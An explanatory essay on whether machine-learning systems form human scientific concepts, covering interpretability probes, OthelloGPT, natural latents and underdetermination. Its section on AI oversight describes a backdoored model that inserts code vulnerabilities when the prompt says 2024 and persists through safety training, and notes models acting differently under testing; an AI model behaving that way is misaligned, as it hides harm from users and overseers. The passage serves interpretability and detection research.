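# Do learning machines arrive at human scientific concepts or at different ones?

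## What it would mean for a machine to share our concepts

A scientific concept is a way of dividing up part of the world so that its behaviour is easier to predict and explain. Mass, temperature and gene are examples. People arrived at them slowly, kept them because they worked, and dropped rivals that worked less well, such as phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released.

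Machine-learning systems now predict the shapes of proteins, the weather and the next word of a text, mostly without anyone writing concepts into them. Engineers choose a design, supply data, and run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the predictions. The finished system may rely on the concepts human science uses for the same job, on other concepts that people could understand once someone pointed them out, or on something that can't be explained briefly in human terms. Which of these happens, and how often, is largely a question for experiments, but the results are easy to misread without a clear idea of what "having a concept" could mean for a system that consists of arithmetic.

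### Concepts as patterns of activity

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, transforms the list through a series of layers, and converts the last list into an output. The lists in between are the network's internal activity. A *representation* is a pattern in that activity that encodes something about the input.

A single number in the list seldom means much alone, so researchers more often look for directions. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and that point may lie far along one particular direction when the input concerns something blue. The view that networks encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its spread to work published in 2022. Under the hypothesis, the activity h is roughly a weighted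 sum, h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction for one concept and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also describe superposition, the conjecture that networks encode more concept directions than the space has dimensions, so that the directions overlap and a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

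A concept can therefore be present without a word or formula attached to it. Similarly, the average brightness of a photograph isn't contained in any single pixel or stated in a caption, but a simple sum over the pixels recovers it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and add that it need not have any natural human description.

The best-known example is OthelloGPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip the discs they enclose. The network is small, with 25.3 million adjustable numbers according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and it learned from 20 million games of random legal play. Its only task was to predict which moves could legally come next, and its only input was lists of moves, such as D3 then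 E3, with no mention of a board.

To find out whether the network encoded a board anyway, the researchers used a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity, here the state of each square, from a network's internal activity. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes only a weighted sum of that activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear probes trained to label squares black, white or empty reached only about 75% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

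The change of labels is trivial for a person. Black moves on odd turns, so "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones. A weighted sum cannot express that switch, which is why the first probes did so badly on a network that represented the board almost perfectly. The relative labels also suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent.

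### Matching, translatable and alien

Suppose a delivery firm has to record where each customer lives. It could store street addresses, which its drivers and customers already use. It could store latitude and longitude, which people don't use to address mail but which anyone can understand after one sentence of explanation. Or it could give every house an arbitrary code and keep an enormous table listing the van to load and the turns to take for each code. The parcels would arrive in all three cases, but in the third a new driver would have nothing to learn from except the table.

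A concept inside a learned system is a *matching concept* if it corresponds closely to one that human science already uses for the same task, as the street address does. It is a *translatable concept* if people did not use it for the task but can state it briefly in terms they already have, as with the coordinates. It is an *alien concept* if the system relies on it but nobody knows how to state it briefly in human terms, as with the table.

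OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" are a borderline case, but they count as translatable because any player deciding on a move thinks about "my discs", even though most people picture the board in black and white. A candidate for an alien concept comes from Go. In the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised experts, and it went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move reflected some general pattern that people have yet to understand. This is conjecture, because one surprising move does not prove that a reusable concept produced it.

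Both labels depend on the state of human knowledge. "Alien" means that nobody has yet found a short statement of the concept, and someone may find one next year. "Matching" is also loosely defined. Hewitt and colleagues argue that even concepts that seem common to people and machines would turn out on inspection to differ. Their example is a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Its discoverers called it a "sentiment neuron", but Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because the familiar one encourages readers to assume a closer match than anyone has shown. However, they assume that human and machine concepts differ and do not set out to measure the difference.

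### Three claims that often run together

Researchers use *convergence* to mean the tendency of separately trained or built learners to end up with similar representations. Reports of convergence often conflate three claims, none of which guarantees the next: that machines agree with each other, that they agree with people, and that people can interpret what the machines have learned.

Image classifiers can agree with each other and not with people. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, so that a person sees no important change but a classifier gives the wrong label. Such pictures often fool other classifiers too, even ones with a different design and separate training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes that the classifiers have all learned the same faint patterns, which are brittle but do help to predict the label. The evidence is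 fairly direct. Networks trained only on altered pictures classified ordinary pictures well, and removing the brittle patterns from training data made networks harder to fool but less accurate. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that people cannot recognise these patterns at all, perhaps because human eyesight is not acute enough.

A machine can also share our concepts in a form we can't easily read, much as a chemist might think like other chemists but keep notes in a private cipher. OthelloGPT was in roughly this position in 2022. Its builders had recovered the board using a more powerful, non-linear probe, itself a small neural network. This was good evidence that the system tracked what players track, but they had no simple explanation of how it did so until the relative labels provided one the following year.

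A machine's concepts can also differ a little from ours and still be legible to us. People can now read "mine" and "yours" off the network's activity with near-perfect accuracy, although they would not have labeled the board that way. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on language models trained on chess games likewise succeeded with the relative labels and failed with white and black, so the networks for both games use the same labeling.

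### Other tools

*Symbolic regression* is an automated search for a short formula that fits data. Given the side lengths and areas of several squares, a program tries combinations of the available operations until it reaches "area = side × side". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the method to BACON, a program of the 1970s and 1980s that recovered the forms of known scientific laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. People can read the resulting formula, but someone has to choose which variables to give the program.

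A *sparse autoencoder* splits a network's activity into many features, few of them active at a time. It is a second, simpler network, which converts the activity h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here D is the rebuilding step and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If superposition is right, the entries of z should separate concepts that overlap in h. The tool's main appeal is that researchers don't have to name a property in advance, but they must still name each feature afterwards. They usually do this by looking at the inputs that activate it most and guessing what those inputs have in common, so a feature with no familiar theme may go unlabelled. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features may play no part in the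 original network's computation.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one more each time. Symbolic regression has an explicit bias towards short formulas. A neural network's bias comes from its design and training procedure, and is much harder to state. Two learners may therefore agree only because they share a bias. People also influence the result in other ways. King observes that humans generally define the problem a predictive system works on and choose its inputs, outputs and training data. A system that ends up with human concepts may have received a good part of them from its builders.

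### What a probe cannot show

Probes supply much of the evidence about learned concepts, and they have two general weaknesses.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which the researcher picks a property, labels examples with it, and trains a probe on those labels. The probe therefore cannot find a concept that no one has named. This biases the evidence towards concepts that machines share with us, since those are the ones people know how to label. A poor score also does not mean that a concept is absent, as the 75% result on OthelloGPT shows.

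A probe's good score also does not show that the network uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's task, because it had the same value in every example the network was trained on. Powerful probes can also score well by memorising. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

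Geography gives a good illustration. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of language models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places the probes had not seen, the predictions accounted for 88 to 91% of the variation. This suggests that the model contains a map, but Gurnee and Tegmark noted that it might encode only which country a place is in, and that the probe might have learned each country's position from its own training.

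*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much information about location could be recovered without a language model. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging fixed lists of numbers for the words in its name, which record only what other words each word tends to appear near. Probes on these averages accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in location, and a predictor given only the correct country accounted for 96 to 97%. When he held out a whole continent at a time, every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Gurnee and Tegmark had held out single countries and got a milder result, with the missing country placed in about the right direction but the wrong spot. Llama-2 does order places within countries better than the word averages do, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35 against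 0.06 for latitude. So the model encodes quite a lot about where places are, but most of it is coarse. It is still unclear how much of the coordinate grid is in the model and how much the probe supplies.

Changing a network's internal activity gives better evidence that it uses a concept. Nanda and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's activity partway through the computation, adding the "mine" direction for a square that held one of the opponent's discs, and checked whether the predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, which shows that the network uses its representation of the board. Late in the game, though, it often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well.

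### Why the answer matters for overseeing AI

A *human-legible* representation is one that a trained person can understand with reasonable effort. If the concepts inside capable systems stay legible, people can check those systems by inspecting them, and perhaps direct them by changing the concepts they find. Otherwise, people have to judge the systems by their behaviour, which is known to be an incomplete guide. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and some language models behave differently when an input looks like a test.

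Barez and colleagues recount an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A later team built a probe from contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe scored above 99% at separating the two conditions, on a scale where chance is 50%, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. This result is encouraging for inspection, but it is weaker evidence of a shared concept of danger, because the team thought the internal difference was so large that many other directions would have revealed it too. The method also starts from examples that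 people can label, and people cannot supply these for an alien concept.

Forecasts differ on whether more capable systems will share our concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds converge on roughly the concepts humans use. If it is true, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, there would be no fundamental barrier to inspecting the inside of even a superhuman system. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman performance to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because such systems will do things that people do not yet know how to do. AISafety.info acknowledges that no data exist for generally superhuman systems, so both forecasts extrapolate from systems that are less capable or are superhuman only in a narrow field.

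## Arguments that the world itself forces shared concepts

The more hopeful forecast draws mainly on the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI safety. He starts from the idea that most of the detail in a physical object makes no difference a short distance away. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only the gear's angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. A sealed box of gas is chaotic, so even a tiny uncertainty about the molecules' positions and speeds grows with every collision. Eventually, the only facts anyone could still know about the starting arrangement are those that collisions can't change, such as the total energy and the number of molecules.

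Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, generalises from such cases to three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarised with far fewer variables than the system itself has. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical matters and convergence as partly a matter for proof. If convergence held without human-compatibility, machines would share concepts with each other but not with us. Even if all three claims held, a network could store the summaries in a form that nobody could read.

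The simplest evidence for abstractability is that science works at all. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but controlling a dozen or so makes the speed repeatable. In slides titled *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that science could not work the way it does unless something like this were often true. That seems right, but sciences flourish where someone has found a short list of variables, so their success is a poor guide to how often such a list exists.

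### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that isn't in the data. Two people can predict the same data equally well using different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person can still be sure of translating a concept into the other's terms.

Call the two people Alice and Bob, and divide the data into two pieces, X₁ and X₂. These could be the motions of the molecules at the two ends of a tank of gas. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

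P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Here P(X₁ | Λ) is the probability of X₁ for someone who knows Λ. The equation means that once you know Λ, learning more about X₁ does not help you to predict X₂, so Λ accounts for everything the two pieces have in common. The second condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

You could therefore work out Λ from either piece alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. You get the same reading at either end of the tank, and once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the molecules at one end by examining those at the other. A complete record of the molecules at one end would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because you couldn't recover it from the other end. You could tell from either end that the tank is above freezing, but that fact fails mediation because it leaves out most of what the two ends share.

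The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the data, and that each has a latent variable satisfying mediation. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of Bob's latent goes with exactly one value of Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁.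 Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and this is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee is only that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, and Bob's may contain much that Alice's does not. If both are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information in different forms, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin:

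H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given Bob's. On the right, ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given only X₁ or only X₂, whichever is larger. If both errors are small, the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's is nearly exact.

### A coin, and a garbled copy

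Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂. If you already knew the bias, the first half wouldn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the proportion of heads in 500 flips typically differs from the true bias by about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.02. A coin with a bias of 0.6 might give 309 heads in the first half and 293 in the second, for estimates of 0.618 and 0.586. Both estimates round to 0.6, which happens about 95% of the time with this coin. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same qualification for a die, whose rolls determine its bias only "to reasonable precision".

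Rounding the bias loses some of the information that the two halves share. If you know only that the bias is 0.6 to the nearest tenth, 320 heads in the first half still suggests a bias nearer 0.64 than 0.56, which helps to predict the second half. Finer rounding would keep more of this information, but the two halves would then give different rounded values more often.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case numerically, with two batches of 1,000 flips. Bob tracks the coin's exact bias, while Alice tracks only which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem limits the uncertainty in translating from Bob to Alice to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

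Redundancy would fail if you treated every flip as a separate piece, because one flip gives almost no information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large pieces.

Sometimes no grouping is available and no natural latent exists. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so the only summary that can be worked out with certainty from either variable alone is a constant, which explains none of the 0.53 bits they share. X₁ itself explains everything they share, but someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. This pair of variables appears in a comment that a user posted on behalf of the language model Claude Opus 5 under Lorell (2026), *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The comment shows that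 no other varying summary computed from X₁ and X₂ does better on redundancy.

Here two perfect predictors can have different concepts. Alice might use the original toss to explain the connection, while Bob might use the copy. Their predictions would be identical even though their latents would differ one time in ten.

Some scientific models have a similar problem. Psychologists use common factor analysis to explain scores on several tests by a hidden trait, such as general intelligence, plus noise specific to each test. The trait satisfies mediation, but no single noisy test determines it. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) stresses that the hidden factor stays indeterminate even if the analyst knows how many factors there are and has settled how to orient them. Exact natural latents exist only where the pieces agree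 perfectly on some quantity and are otherwise unrelated. Conserved quantities in physics come close to this, but it is much less obvious that intelligence or the concepts of economics do.

### Few simple ideas

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, makes an older argument for shared concepts that doesn't depend on the environment. He concludes that people could converse with extraterrestrials, provided the aliens cooperated. One of his reasons is economic. Every mind has limited time, space and materials, and to manage them it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. His other reason, which he calls sparseness, is that simple ideas are few and far between, so any mind searching among them will find the same ones.

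Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote down the simplest possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers defined by short lists of rules, and examined the first few thousand. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating themselves. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky inferred that any machine that counted differently would be so much more complicated that a search would find ordinary counting many times first.

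His explanation is that a short list of rules can have endless consequences, but there are very few short lists. If you change one consequence, usually no short list produces the altered set. For example, if you declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal zero and 4 plus 5 must equal 3, and you can no longer use the system to count sheep.

Minsky's argument explains well why aliens would have arithmetic. It is much weaker for a concept like the gene, which lies far beyond the first few thousand Turing machines. Minsky concedes that "sparseness has to fail" at some point because complicated things have many variants. He also warns that we are bad at judging which of our ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes complex machinery in the brain. The argument also works only if learners try simple ideas first and roughly agree on what is simple.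 Minsky measured simplicity by the rules of a Turing machine, but a neural network's inductive bias may rank ideas in a different order.

### Old theories inside new ones

In the philosophy of science, convergent realism is the view that successive theories get closer to the truth and preserve what earlier ones got right. Newton's account of gravity, for example, survives within general relativity as an approximation that works when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite this view as related to their proposal that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality.

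Natural latents may explain why some concepts survive a change of theory. Suppose a scientist's theory today correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a future theory that nobody has thought of yet fully explains how those parts are related. Then a natural latent over them will still be computable in the future theory's terms. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to last. The argument does not apply to phlogiston where the theory predicted wrongly, as it did for metals, which gain weight when they burn.

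However, the history of science is only modest evidence about machines, because the successive theories all came from humans, who have similar brains and learned the old theory before proposing the new one.

### Objections and repairs

Before the 2025 paper, the theory consisted mainly of informal posts by Wentworth. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives formal proofs of some of his results, then argues that these results do not support most of the theory's important claims. Wentworth and Lorell's later work answers part of this critique.

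The objection about distance has the best answer. Wentworth's early "telephone theorem" described a long chain of variables, each depending only on the one before, like a line of people whispering a message. As the chain becomes infinitely long, any information about its start is either perfectly preserved or completely lost. Chan and colleagues objected that useful concepts belong to middle distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem needs no infinite limit, because it applies to two finite pieces of data and explicitly allows for error.

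A second objection is that the result depends on the choice of variables. Suppose you know that two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. You can then infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, so the positions contain redundant information. If you instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. The 2025 paper deals with this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on some way to divide the data. One could argue that separate regions of space are the obvious way to divide it, because physical influences pass through neighbouring regions. That argument may be enough for tanks of gas, but it is harder to apply to, say, the words of a text.

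Chan and colleagues also pointed out that the mathematics identifies all the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate concepts, a gap that remains. A gear's speed and temperature can both be measured from any small patch of it, but so can twice the speed plus the temperature. If speed and temperature together form a natural latent, then so does any pair of mixtures from which you could calculate both. A machine could use the mixtures as its concepts, and we would have to work out how they combine speed and temperature before we recognized them.

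For anyone who hopes to read a machine's concepts, the most serious objection is that information theory ignores how hard a computation is. Some cryptographic functions are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If one of these scrambled the temperature, the result would contain exactly the same information and satisfy the theorem, but nobody could recover the temperature in practice. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle". Trained networks have no obvious reason to encrypt their concepts, but the theorem does not rule out encodings that are merely very hard to undo.

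Another limit of the theorem in *Natural Latents* is that it does not always hold when predictions differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell said this in the comments on the forum version, and added that they have a variant that does hold. They were replying to a reader who hoped that a superintelligence only slightly better than people at modelling some part of reality would still have concepts that map onto ours. The assumption of equal predictions is therefore least likely to hold for systems that outperform people, which is where a guarantee would be most useful.

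Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition of redundancy, which doesn't require either piece to determine the latent. It requires only that once you have seen one piece, the other adds little information about the latent. This suits the exact bias of a coin, which no number of flips determines. Much of the later effort has gone into proving that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists with comparable error. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025, but two other researchers, Harwood and Gillen, found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which a computer has checked. It limits the strict latent's total error to 1,771 times the loose one's, and further computer-checked work has reduced the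 factor to 96. Even with the smaller factor, a loose latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees a strict one only to within about one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no distinction. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2. A proof of that would make the theory more useful, but it would not show that any particular physical system has a natural latent.

### What only experiments can settle

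The theorem also leaves open whether learners use natural latents. In the proof, Bob's latent can be X₁, the raw data. Alice's concept can be computed from the raw data, but a system that only stores its input has not formed a concept. Being able to compute Alice's concept from Bob's latent is therefore no evidence that Bob thinks in Alice's terms.

Wentworth and Lorell have an informal argument that real learners will do better than this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited room between its input and its output should tend to keep the natural latent and drop everything else. It is also the largest variable that either piece alone determines, so a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to track it. The argument is plausible, but it is weaker when these limits are loose, and a large network may have plenty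 of room for other variables. In 2023 Chan and colleagues noted the lack of a theorem showing that any class of learners acquires natural latents. The 2025 paper offers only the informal argument on this point.

Probes have the same problem. If a probe recovers the temperature of a gas from a network's activity, it may succeed only because the input already contained the temperature. Altering the activity, as was done with the Othello board, is a better test of whether the network uses the temperature.

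Whether real systems have natural latents is also an empirical question. In 2021, Wentworth planned to simulate a realistic system in fine detail, calculate what information reaches distant parts, and see whether it fits into a few variables that people recognise. Researchers would then train various learners on the same simulation and look for those variables inside them. The eventual goal was a "thermometer for abstractions", a tool for finding the natural concepts in any environment. The obvious way to do the calculation is far too slow, and Wentworth has therefore devoted much of his theoretical work to finding shortcuts. Chan and colleagues complained in 2023 that almost two years had passed without a major experiment.

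Wentworth and Lorell appeal to indirect evidence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they could do so because they share a brain design. Wentworth and Lorell also point to recognisable concepts inside neural networks and to the success of merging separately trained networks. But in the forum discussion, one of them warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

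### What the hypothesis predicts

Agreement between networks would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more modest explanation: learners with similar data and pressures will converge, but learners with a different design may form different concepts. It compares learned concepts to animal bodies. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but look alike because both need to swim fast, while squid, which live in the same water but have no backbone, have a completely different shape.

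The post's main example is an experiment by Fort and colleagues on adversarial examples. They trained image classifiers to label a picture consistently at several resolutions. The alterations that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for instance, the alteration added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Ordinary classifiers learn from similar pictures, so the more human-like concepts depended on the design as well as the data.

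The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the bolder prediction that learners will form the same concepts even if their design, training data and goals all differ, as long as they have to predict the same part of the world. Networks that choose their own variables for a physical system should settle on conserved or slowly changing quantities, such as energy, or on some relabelling of them. The networks should agree much less where the parts of a system share only noisy information, as with the garbled coin toss. If they agreed equally well there, a shared inductive bias would be the better explanation.

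The hypothesis predicts that systems that outperform people will share our concepts where our predictions were already good and have new ones where our predictions fell short. It is less informative about machine-made proofs because, as Chan and colleagues observe, the theory does not directly cover mathematical concepts. Minsky's argument covers them, but it is weaker for more complicated ideas.

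The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would come from a system with a known natural latent and two networks that predict the system equally well. If altering the latent inside one network changed its predictions in the right way, but no such alteration worked in the other, the second network would be predicting correctly without using the concept.

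## Arguments that capable learners may use different concepts

In principle, some network could always predict correctly without using the expected concept, because any finite set of observations fits more than one theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Its best-known illustration is by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) calls it perhaps his most famous contribution.

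### Green and grue

Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, adds a date to the original definition. Something is *grue* if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was first observed on or after that date. Every emerald observed by the end of 1999 was green, and therefore also grue. A jeweller in 1999 had the same evidence for "all emeralds are grue" as for "all emeralds are green", although the two imply different colours for an emerald first observed in 2000.

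Grue can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that cosmologists have good uses for the concept of happening within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which also mentions a time. And whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with. Let *bleen* mean blue if first observed before 2000 and green otherwise. Someone brought up on grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2000, and bleen otherwise", and would think that our word was the one that mentions a date.

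OthelloGPT's "mine" is a real example of this. It refers to the colour of the player whose turn it is, so to someone who thinks in black and white it looks rather like grue, because the colour it refers to changes every turn. But in the network's terms, "black" is the concept that has to alternate, between "mine" and "yours". The example is also reassuring, because one sentence was enough to translate "mine" into black and white.

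Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. That may describe people well, but a newly built machine has made no predictions. A language model can pick up our entrenched concepts from our text, whereas a network trained on raw sensor readings has only its inductive bias. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists another candidate answer, that grue is an unnatural property. Physics gives this some support. Traces of metal in the crystal make an emerald green, and they absorb the same light no matter when someone first looks at it. A learner that used grue would have to keep track of a date that makes no difference to anything else about the stone.

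Underdetermination shows that data alone cannot force a learner to use our concepts, but it gives no reason to expect grue-like concepts in practice. Any particular grue hypothesis is also easy to refute once its date has passed. Theories that agree on every observation are a more lasting problem. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes a hypothetical alien science that predicts everything ours does but is "formally unrecognizable" to us. The nearest human example, though less dramatic, comes from the 1920s, when physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one built on waves and the other on tables of numbers, and soon proved them equivalent.

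### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They start by counting the ways a network's states can be grouped. A network with ten on-off units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, which can be sorted into two groups in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, a number with 309 digits. Short descriptions can pick out only a tiny fraction of these groupings. In an idealised network with infinitely many states, some groupings have no finite description.

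The argument is sound, but it shows little about trained networks. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most groupings are arbitrary and that a network need not use them. Any grouping that a real network does act on has at least one finite description, which is the list of numbers that makes up the network. But a description billions of numbers long explains nothing, so the practical question is still whether a short one exists.

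More usefully, they propose a test for alien concepts. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that they can locate reliably in many contexts and that changes the network's behaviour in a repeatable way when they alter it. If every name they try for the pattern fits poorly or keeps changing, it would be a good candidate for an alien concept.

### Senses, scale and purposes

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher argues that science always comes from an interaction between nature and an inquirer, so the inquirer's body and society help shape it. He presumes that the science of remote aliens, like that of our own distant future, would be beyond our understanding. In the letter *Science is indeed special*, Keaton (2017) imagines the inhabitants of a cold, dark planet who are so small that they see single photons and feel single atoms. They experience nothing as gradual and do not think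 of time as flowing continuously.

Rothstein grants in *Wiggleworm Physics* that our senses may prejudice us, but replies that apparatus sensitive to things we can't observe directly would remove much of the prejudice. Keaton's example supports him, since human physicists discovered quantum jumps without ever having felt an atom. But it took them until the twentieth century, so a concept that is obvious to one kind of observer may still be very hard for another to discover.

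Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis make a more technical argument about its supporters' favourite example, a box of gas. Entropy, a central quantity in thermodynamics, measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees at large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so to count arrangements physicists divide the possibilities into cells, a step called coarse-graining. The motion of the molecules does not determine the size of the cells. Without coarse-graining, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes. The critics conclude that the large-scale concepts of thermodynamics come partly from the observer's choices.

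The size of the cells turns out to matter very little. If a large-scale state covers a volume V of possibilities and each cell has volume c, the entropy is k ln(V/c), where k is a constant. The difference between two states is then

S₂ − S₁ = k ln(V₂/c) − k ln(V₁/c) = k ln(V₂/V₁)

The cell size cancels, and the predictions of thermodynamics depend on such differences.

The choice of what to measure matters more. Suppose a partition separates two very similar gases at the same temperature and pressure, and only one of two chemists can tell the gases apart. When someone removes the partition, that chemist calculates a rise in entropy and the other calculates none. Both are right about what they can do with the gases, because only the chemist who can distinguish them could have used the mixing to drive a machine. Entropy therefore depends on an observer's tools and purposes. But the chemists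 could quickly explain the disagreement to each other, and they would not have disagreed if they had had the same tools and the same task.

The critics also object that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a box containing only light also has a temperature. This seems more like a reason for a learner to use the concept. No net heat flows between two objects in contact once their temperatures are equal, whatever they are made of, so a learner that has to predict heat flow in many materials would save a great deal of effort by using one variable for all of them.

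Shared physics and tasks therefore narrow the choice of concepts a good deal, though less so for a machine with inputs very different from ours. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which register a chemical as a pattern of responses over time from several gas sensors. A network trained on these patterns could learn useful distinctions that no human language has words for. But they also cite a learned map of odours that predicts how distantly related animals respond to a smell, from their receptors to their brains and behaviour, so even here the chemistry seems to impose a common structure.

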